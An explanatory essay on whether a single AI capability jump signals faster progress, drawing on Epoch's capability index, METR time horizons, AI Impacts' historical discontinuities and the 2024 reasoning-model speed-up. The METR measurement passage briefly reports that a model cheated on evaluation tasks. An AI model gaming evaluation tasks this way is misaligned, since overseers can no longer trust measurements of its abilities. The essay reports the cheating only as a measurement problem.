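# Should a single jump in AI capability trigger a policy response to faster progress?

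## What is the difference between a jump and faster progress?

Researchers track the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) by giving each new model a common set of tests and plotting its score against its release date. The best scores have risen steadily enough that companies, governments and forecasters extrapolate the trend and plan around it. Occasionally a new model scores well above what the earlier trend predicted for its release date, which is called a capability jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a recent example. A jump is a problem for anyone who has planned safeguards around the old trend, because it could mean that progress has become faster or only that one model is ahead of the trend.

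In an invented example, an index of AI capability rises 15 points a year. The trend line is at 100 today, and a new model scores 106. The extra six points equal 0.4 years of ordinary progress, so the model has arrived about five months early. Later models may return to the old line. They may instead run parallel to it, six points higher, which is a one-off gain that statisticians call a level shift. Or their scores may keep rising faster than before, which is a rate change. The table shows the scores of new models in each case, with a doubled slope for the rate change.

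| What later models do | At the jump | 3 months on | 12 months on | 24 months on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old line | 106 | 104 | 115 | 130 |
| Run parallel, 6 points above it | 106 | 110 | 121 | 136 |
| Climb twice as fast | 106 | 114 | 136 | 166 |

The rows for a one-off gain and a doubling of the pace are identical on the day of the jump. They differ by only about four points after three months, and by 30 points after two years.

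These numbers are close to real ones. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch's trend line, extended to mid-November 2026, reaches 168. Its 90% prediction band for the next record-setting model runs from about 164 to 174, so a model six points above the line would be at the upper edge. Even if the pace doesn't change, about one record-setting model in twenty should score above the band. Individual scores are also uncertain. For Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, Epoch gives a 90% range of 159 to 166, which is wider than the four-point gap in the table.

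### How the scores are made

A capability index condenses many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind ECI because most benchmarks wear out within months or a few years. Once every strong model scores near 100%, the test can no longer tell them apart. Their solution resembles one from educational testing. An examiner can compare two pupils who sat different papers as long as enough other pupils sat both, since the overlap reveals which paper was harder. ECI treats models as the pupils and benchmarks as the papers, and assumes that

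expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores on it rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. It uses no release dates, so the straight line that appears when Epoch plots the results over time is a finding and not an assumption.

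A single benchmark is a poor guide to the size of a jump because benchmarks differ in slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability improves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model climbs from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Combining benchmarks reduces this problem, and the index now draws on 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

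The units of Epoch AI's capability index are arbitrary. Epoch sets the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the 2025 model GPT-5 at 150. It illustrates the gap with the two models' results on a practice version of an American mathematics competition, 7% and 87%. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, they scored 1% and 25%. Epoch explains that a score means nothing by itself, but a change in the slope of the trend does indicate faster or slower progress. That holds only to the extent that ten points are the same step everywhere on the scale, and they may not be. The essay *General capability* compares the scale to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as going from 85 to 100. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI. According to an online summary titled *Epoch AI*, the company adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks,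 most of them its own, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

The other common yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the human time grows. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

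For GPT-5 that point was about two hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's chance of success also varied among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

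Time horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts usually state the pace as a doubling time. When Epoch launched ECI, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, a six-point jump would mean that AI could complete tasks a little more than twice as long.

### Four explanations of a jump

An apparent jump may be measurement error. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and METR (2026) estimates that the limited choice of tasks often leaves a model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The uncertainty is greater at the longest horizons, where tasks are scarce. Claude Opus 4.6 came out above the trend in early 2026, but Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, who works at METR, insisted that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended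 on how METR scored tasks on which the model cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR did not endorse any of these figures. It has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

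Part of a jump can also come from the scale used to measure capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Raising it tenfold again, to 5 hours, takes a much larger gain, although both increases look the same size on the usual chart.

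If an apparent jump comes from random error, the next few models should return to the old trend line. An error shared by all later models would persist. For example, if developers all start tuning their models to the same benchmarks, every later score is inflated, and the chart shows a one-off gain that never happened. Such errors affect the slope of the trend less than they affect any single point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.

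A second possibility is that the model really is that much better, but for a reason that will not repeat. Suppose a developer uses several times its usual computing power on one model. If it can also give later models the same multiple of the computing power it had planned for them, they will keep the six-point gain and improve at the old rate of 15 points a year. If it cannot, their scores will drift back towards the old trend, even though the gain was real. A return to trend therefore does not prove that the original score was wrong.

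A jump may also be the start of faster progress that has ordinary causes, such as faster growth in computing power, more researchers, or a new method that developers can keep improving. This happened with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. The best ECI scores rose by 6 points a year among models without this training and by 14 points a year among models with it. The new method and developers' later improvements to it are enough to explain that change, without assuming that AI was doing the research.

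The explanation that worries people most is a feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. An ordinary speed-up settles at a new steady rate for as long as its cause lasts, while a feedback loop could keep accelerating unless something that AI cannot speed up, such as the supply of chips, holds it back. In the first few months, though, both would look like the same steeper line on the chart.

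### Danger, pace and cause

Arguments about a striking new model often conflate three questions: whether the new capability is dangerous in itself, whether the pace of progress has changed, and whether AI is causing that change. Each question needs different evidence, and the answers can differ.

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do and who can use it. Testers can find out whether it helps a novice build a weapon without knowing anything about the trend in capabilities. A model can reach a dangerous level of capability while staying exactly on the trend line, and one far above the line may owe its lead to competition mathematics. A model can also pose little danger and still show warning signs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026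 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Measuring the pace of progress requires scores over time, and one model provides only one score. Establishing the cause requires evidence from inside the companies about computing budgets, staffing and how researchers spend their days. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic's policy has separate conditions for how fast progress is going and whether AI automation plausibly explains it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined both. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times,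 and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

The line on a chart of AI capability could stay straight even while AI does a large share of the research, because the remaining problems have become harder at the same time. Anyone who watched only for jumps would miss this change.

### Why the pace matters to policy

Much of AI safety policy consists of if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt a stated safeguard or restriction if a stated condition is observed. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses the example of a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Under the commitment, the model's developer may deploy it only where determined users reliably fail to extract that advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it.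 A developer that cannot meet those terms must hold off until it can. If-then commitments are appealing because people who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does.

The condition in that example is about what a model can do and doesn't mention speed. But the primer suggests that a company prepare by forecasting when its models will reach the dangerous capability, which requires assuming a pace of progress. The company would then give its teams the resources to have the safeguards ready by that date.

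Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build and the capability it guards against is 24 months away on the old trend. The company can wait a year before starting. If the pace doubles today, the capability will arrive in 12 months, so the company has to start at once. On the invented index, the frontier gains 30 points during those 12 months instead of the planned 15, so the finished safeguard has to handle models originally expected in 24 months. In general, if progress becomes r times as fast, a safeguard that takes t months to build has to handle the capabilities originally expected after r × t months.

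A one-off gain of six extra points puts the frontier 4.8 months ahead of plan, and it stays 4.8 months ahead however long a safeguard takes to build. For a filter that engineers can build in three months, that is worse than a doubling of the pace, which would put the frontier only three months ahead by the time the filter was ready. For a law or a secure data centre that takes two years, doubling the pace would put the frontier 24 months ahead, compared with about five months after the one-off gain.

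## How often do technologies jump, and does faster progress follow?

A doubling in the pace of progress upsets a two-year plan far more than a one-off gain does, so a planner who sees a jump wants to know how often faster progress follows. AI's record is short, but ships, bridges, explosives and aircraft have longer ones. The research group AI Impacts collected jumps in these technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) to estimate how likely a jump in AI is.

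### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls a jump a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* counts every jump of ten years or more and classifies those of at least 100 years as large.

One technology that jumped is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Mercury, the first one discovered, in 1911, superconducts only within about 4 kelvin (K) of absolute zero. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record was 35 K in 1986, a rise of about 31 K in 75 years, or 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a ceramic with the formula YBa2Cu3O7 raised it to 93 K. At the old rate, that 58 K rise would have taken 141 years. It took one year, which put the record 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

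The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researchers use for the earlier trend. They usually assumed linear or exponential growth. Under that assumption, the steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that keeps steepening towards a fixed date. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

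Many of the trends were so sparse or erratic that a new point could easily miss the best-guess line. A researcher therefore judged each jump individually, and the group calls a jump "robust" if the researcher found it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend.

In 21 case studies, the team examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of earlier progress, 39 of them large. These jumps came from 63 events, because one event can move several trends. Eighteen trends had no jumps. Only 20 jumps were robust, and only ten events clearly exceeded a century of earlier progress.

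| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Steamship Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
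| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Length of bridge span | about 130 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

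A record can jump without any speed-up in the underlying technology. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but this could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the flight in 1919, the record reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement all at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that a weapon like the Paris Gun, Germany's long-range gun of the First World War, may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The Great Eastern, the largest ship of its time, apparently never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years.

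Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A capability index that pools many benchmarks is arguably more like the second group. The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, and neither had a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 program only four years ahead of the trend stands out on the chart.

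At 14 points a year, ten years of AI progress would be 140 points on Epoch's index, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The six-point jump in the invented example equaled five months of progress. The historical frequencies describe far larger jumps, so they are a poor guide to how often a model will arrive a few months early.

### Cases chosen because they looked likely to jump

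Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust. A typical technology is probably less likely to have one, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It favoured cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. AI Impacts therefore treats its frequencies as loose upper bounds, though it notes that it examined only short periods of some trends and may have missed jumps outside them.

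About one in seventy new data points was a large, robust jump, and an average trend had one about every thousand years. The rate per year depends heavily on long stretches of ancient history with few records, so the share of data points is more useful for a field with new records every few months.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) called the base rate of jumps "extremely low". At that point the group had verified around five examples and had not finished the full study. By 2020 Grace thought jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

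The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and read about each one. He judged that 19 had probably jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors.

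Sempere guessed that a third of the big leaps would pass the stricter test for a large, robust jump. That gave four technologies in 50, which he rounded to a 10% chance that a technology jumps at some point in its lifetime. He put the chance of the jump coming in any given year at about 1% for a technology that does jump, which works out at 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random. His method can include technologies that lack good data, but it relies on one person's quick judgements. He suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many leaps.

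One of the researchers behind the larger study replied that the estimate might still be too high. The two projects overlapped on eight technologies. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausible big leaps, and the larger study had confirmed a large, robust jump in three. Taken alone, that suggests somewhat more than a third of the big leaps would pass the test. But some entries on Sempere's list were whole fields, such as robotics. A field with many technologies has probably had a leap in at least one of them, even if leaps are rare in each, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower.

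The researcher added that AI might be better seen as a broad field, in which case around 40% could be about right. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to settle much. If the true share were 32%, two hits and three hits out of eight would be almost equally likely, at 28% and 27%. His own estimate for AI was 30%, which he said he had not reached in a principled way.

### What happened to the pace afterwards

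Grace also took a quick look at what happened after jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp rate change at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the relationship is real, Grace writes, a jump greatly raises the chance of further fast progress, but someone should check the observation before relying on it.

That count shows how many of the trends that changed pace also jumped. A planner who has seen a jump needs to know how often jumps come with a change of pace, which could be rare even if nearly all changes of pace came with jumps.

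The method of measurement also makes some of the overlap automatic. Suppose a trend becomes r times as steep, without any leap, and the next record comes g years later. That record adds r × g years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the g years that have passed leaves an apparent jump of

(r − 1) × g years.

If a trend becomes six times as steep and records come two years apart, the next record shows up as a ten-year jump even though there was no sudden leap. AI Impacts did allow for new rates of progress, but generally only from the third point of a faster trend. Its researchers did not immediately expect much faster progress after one jump, but they did after two in a row. This was in effect a rule for interpreting a single striking result, though they adopted it for bookkeeping and not because they had tested its predictions.

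In contrast to Grace's observation, unpublished work by members of the same group found that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, based on data from AI and other technologies. That work was very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, so the collection as a whole leaves the question open.

In aviation, a jump began a period of faster progress. In 1956, the British Fairey Delta 2 raised the airspeed record from 822 to 1,132 miles an hour. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year, so the jump equaled 19 years of progress at that rate. From the last record before the Fairey Delta 2 to 1965, the record rose by an average of 129 miles an hour each year, eight times the old rate. Even excluding the jump, the average was about 100 miles an hour each year,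 more than six times the old rate. The fast period did not last, and the official record has stood since 1976.

Superconductors also seemed to enter a period of faster progress. AI Impacts estimates that the record temperature rose by 0.41 K a year before the 1987 jump and 5.7 K a year after it, about 14 times as fast. But much of the gain came almost at once. Related ceramics raised the record to around 125 K by 1988, and it didn't pass 130 K until 1993. Extending the trend from 1986 to 1988 would have predicted room-temperature superconductors by about 1992, but in 1993 the record was still some 160 degrees short.

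An observer of land speed records who waited for a jump would have missed the car that introduced a new technology. The first jet-powered car to set a record, in 1963, was not ahead of the trend. Faster progress began with the jet cars that followed it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* compares the stretches just before and after the second of them, in 1964, and finds that the record's rate of increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year. The faster stretch it measures runs only through 1965.

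Elsewhere in the collection, some jumps were followed by decades of faster progress and others by none. The brightest artificial light had been improving by about half a percent a year until argon flashes, made with explosives, set a record in 1943. Over the next 65 years it improved by an average of 90% a year, mostly thanks to lasers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* finds that the doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. By contrast, nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern for about forty years. The Pyramid of Djoser began a run of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

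AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* suggests why progress often speeds up after a breakthrough. The first version of a device is usually poor, so engineers have many easy improvements to make, and they learn faster once they have a working example. This would also explain why some bursts are short, since the easy improvements run out. The essay treats the speedup after breakthroughs as a less robust pattern than others it describes, and gives computer hardware as a counterexample. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, continued smoothly through major changes in the underlying technology.

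### Changes of pace in whole economies

Economic growth has changed pace on a much larger scale. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. A combination of three exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry) matches the data well. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern continued, an economy that now doubles every 15 to 20 years would begin to double about every two months. Hanson says the evidence, which consists of two past transitions, only weakly suggests such a change within the next century.

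In Hanson's model, growth speeds up without a jump because a new growth mode starts as a tiny part of the economy. Suppose a new sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every 15 years while everything else barely grows. The sector needs about a century to become as large as the rest, and for the first few decades the change is hard to see in total output. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the faster growth since the Industrial Revolution could reflect a new mode or a continuous acceleration. Even two centuries later, we can't tell which from total output.

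Growth in American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, has changed pace on a timescale closer to that of policy. It was nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s until 1973, then about 1.5% a year until the mid-1990s, before returning to nearly 3% for about a decade. Both the slowdown and the speed-up were hard to see at the time, because recessions and recoveries move productivity growth by more than the difference between the two rates, and statisticians revise the figures for years afterwards.

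The slowdown of the 1970s coincided with an oil shock and a deep recession, so economists could easily regard it as temporary. Official estimates of how much the economy could produce fell in steps and did not fully reflect the slowdown until near the end of the decade. Economists also took several years to accept the speed-up of the 1990s. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, suspected it in 1996 and resisted pressure to raise interest rates, but most forecasters raised their long-run estimates only around 1999 to 2001.

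The delay in recognizing the slowdown of the 1970s contributed to a serious policy mistake. A central bank that believes the economy has idle capacity tends to keep interest rates low to put it to use. If economists assume that capacity grows by 2.8% a year and it really grows by 1.5%, their estimate is 1.3% too high after one year and more than 6% too high after five. The economist Athanasios Orphanides later reconstructed the estimates Federal Reserve officials had used. He argued that the large shortfall in output they saw was mostly an error, and that it led them to keep policy too loose. Inflation passed 10% in 1974 and again in 1979. Oil prices and political pressure also played a part, so the delay explains only some of the inflation.

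Greenspan's early judgement in 1996 that productivity was growing quickly turned out well, but officials in the 1970s had assumed the same thing and were wrong.

### Three different base rates

The chance that a technology jumps, the chance that its pace changes, and the chance that its pace changes given a jump are three different numbers. For a clear jump of more than a century's progress, Sempere's estimate of 10% over a technology's lifetime is a reasonable starting point, and the 32% from the larger study is a rough upper bound. Sharp changes in pace seem at least as common. Fifteen of the 38 trends (39%) had one, although the choice of cases probably inflates that figure too.

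Once a model has exceeded the trend, the most relevant figure is the chance of a rate change given a jump, which is also the least well measured. Grace's count allows a rough estimate. Of the 20 trends with at least one jump, 14 (70%) had a rate change that coincided with a jump. Of the 18 trends without a jump, at most one had a sharp rate change. This is a strong association, but the 20 trends had 88 jumps in total, many of which may not have come with a rate change. If only one jump in each of the 14 trends did, the chance per jump is 14 out of 88, or 16%.

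The true share could be higher, because some trends may have changed pace more than once. The share could also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a steeper slope alone can look like a jump. When an AI model is five months ahead of the trend, this history justifies raising the estimated chance that progress has sped up, but not assuming by default that it has.

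## Has AI progress sped up before, and how was it noticed?

By most estimates, AI progress on the main public measures became about twice as fast in 2024, and it has stayed faster since. METR raised the possibility of a speedup in March 2025, but there was no solid evidence until around the end of that year.

### The first hints

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon by testing 12 leading models released since 2019. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average.

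The original report also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the measure's 2026 revision, that estimate was based on only six data points. A later version of the paper added o3, which was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Kwa and colleagues still had low confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025, because it was based on only seven models. The long-run trend implied that AI would manage month-long software tasks around mid-2029, but on the recent trend that could happen in 2027 or even late 2026.

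*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The post concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster, but not much faster. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, would produce a leap to an eight-hour horizon by then. But GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and there had been no very large jumps that year.

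Even in mid-January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra was unsure whether AI progress had sped up. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her median forecast only to 24 hours. Three weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

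### Finding the breakpoint

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its capability index, using scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them had set a record. Epoch fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint to these 17 scores, and tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint. The lines fit best with a breakpoint on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

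Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used two standard scores that penalise each extra parameter. Both scores were better with the breakpoint. On the stricter score, the data were about six times as probable with a breakpoint as without one. Epoch also repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, and two lines scored better than one in 80% to 90% of them, depending on the score used.

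The size and date of the change were much less certain. Epoch's 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a smaller speed-up of 40%, with a breakpoint in October 2024.

METR's own revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the old task set and 89 on the new one. So with another year of models, the old tasks alone showed a clear speed-up.

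The new tasks made the trend steeper without any change in the models. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

### Which curve fits best?

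Progress could also have accelerated smoothly, without a breakpoint. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the capability index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The candidates were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with a possible breakpoint, and five smoothly accelerating curves. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

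Epoch compared the curves by cross-validation, which tests each one on data held back from the fit. For the capability index, Epoch first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024, predicted the later scores and measured the errors. It then added the next score, refitted every curve and predicted again, repeating this through the data. Like a forecaster, Epoch fitted the curves only to scores earlier than the ones they predicted. The winning curve had the smallest average error over the six months after each fit.

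Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models had both a one-off gain and a slope two to three times as steep. Separate lines can show a sudden step, unlike lines that must meet at a breakpoint. On Epoch AI's later figures, the line for non-reasoning models stood at 132.6 in mid-September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and the line for reasoning models began at 137.3. The 4.7-point step equals about nine months of progress at the old rate.

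A single straight line fitted the WeirdML scores best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

Two straight lines fit the data best, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. Those curves imply that progress will keep speeding up, whereas the two lines imply a steady, faster pace. The two-line fit also relied on hindsight, since a forecaster in September 2024 could not have known that the new models needed a separate line.

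### What changed in 2024

The date of a breakpoint is a poor guide to its cause. The April breakpoint came five months before the first reasoning models, partly because the fitted lines had to meet. If reasoning models brought both a step up and a steeper slope, connected lines can fit the step only by starting the steeper slope early. In Epoch's September 2026 figures, the reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the other line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

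Models without reasoning training had also started to improve faster. The best of them scored 126.2 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 126.5 in February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) and 137.6 in February 2025 (GPT-4.5). That averages about 6 points a year, but the top score barely changed in the first year and rose 11 points in the second. The early scores are uncertain by several points, so the first year's change may have been larger than it appears, but the second year's gain is too large to dismiss.

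Epoch AI warns that the split between the two kinds of model isn't clean. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, using more computing power while a model answers, and having models write out their reasoning. Written reasoning seems to matter a great deal. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of task models can complete without it has doubled only about once a year.

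### How long recognition took

The delay depends on whether one counts from Epoch's breakpoint or from the first reasoning models.

| Date | Evidence | Months after April 2024 | Months after September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR's tentative note | 11 | 6 |
| August 2025 | ryan_greenblatt: somewhat faster, not much | 16 | 11 |
| December 2025 | Last scores in Epoch AI's breakpoint analysis | 20 | 15 |
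| January 2026 | METR's revision | 22 | 17 |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI's comparison of curves | 24 | 19 |

Part of the delay came from a lack of tools, since researchers developed the method behind the capability index only in 2025, after the change had happened. Even with the index, they could not have confirmed the change immediately. The first reasoning model on Epoch's record list, o1-mini from September 2024, scores 136.6 on today's index. That is four points above the line for non-reasoning models but inside the 90% prediction band, whose upper edge was about 137.7.

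The full version of o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, more than three points above the band and over a year ahead of the old line. An analyst with these scores would have known by then that something had changed, but not whether it was a one-off gain or a change in the rate of progress. If the record had continued from o1 at the old rate, it would have reached about 147 in August 2025 and 149 in December. The actual records were 150 and 155, so the gap was only three points after eight months and six after a year.

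### Could the scales have created the speed-up?

Researchers had argued before about whether jumps in capability came from the scoring method. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities in language models. On some tasks, small models scored near zero, and scores rose sharply once models passed a certain size. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring.

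Suppose a model gets credit for a sum only if all five digits of the answer are right. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of full credit rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement looks sudden. Scores that gave partial credit often rose smoothly. Defenders of emergence answered that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the all-or-nothing score may be what matters in practice. The time horizon also counts each attempt as a success or a failure, but it combines many tasks of different lengths, so a sharp rise on a few of them affects it less.

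A broader objection is that the steps on a capability scale may not be equal, as discussed in *General capability*. If ten points below 130 on Epoch's index represent twice as much real improvement as ten points above it, then progress was steady and the bend in the chart comes from the scale.

Some of the evidence doesn't face this objection because it depends only on how models rank. GPT-4.5, the last model that Epoch counts as non-reasoning, came out in February 2025 with a lower score than o1 had reached two months earlier. Reasoning models were therefore ahead, regardless of how much capability a point represents. But a ranking can't show that they were improving faster. The usual reply is that METR's time horizons, which use a different scale (hours of human work), also began growing faster at about the same time.

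That scale may also be uneven. By METR's original estimates, the best model's horizon rose from about 9 minutes in November 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024. That rise falls entirely within the range Fithian identified as easy, from 2 to 30 minutes, where the horizon would have grown quickly even if ability had improved at the old pace.

However, fast growth continued beyond that stretch. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, or one doubling every 113 days. That rate is rough because both estimates are uncertain, but it is much faster than one doubling every seven months, so the easy stretch can't explain the whole speed-up.

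The two measures could still share a bias because both draw heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI accepts that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The agreement between the measures is therefore good evidence of faster progress on checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence of faster progress on other tasks.

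### Was the faster pace only temporary?

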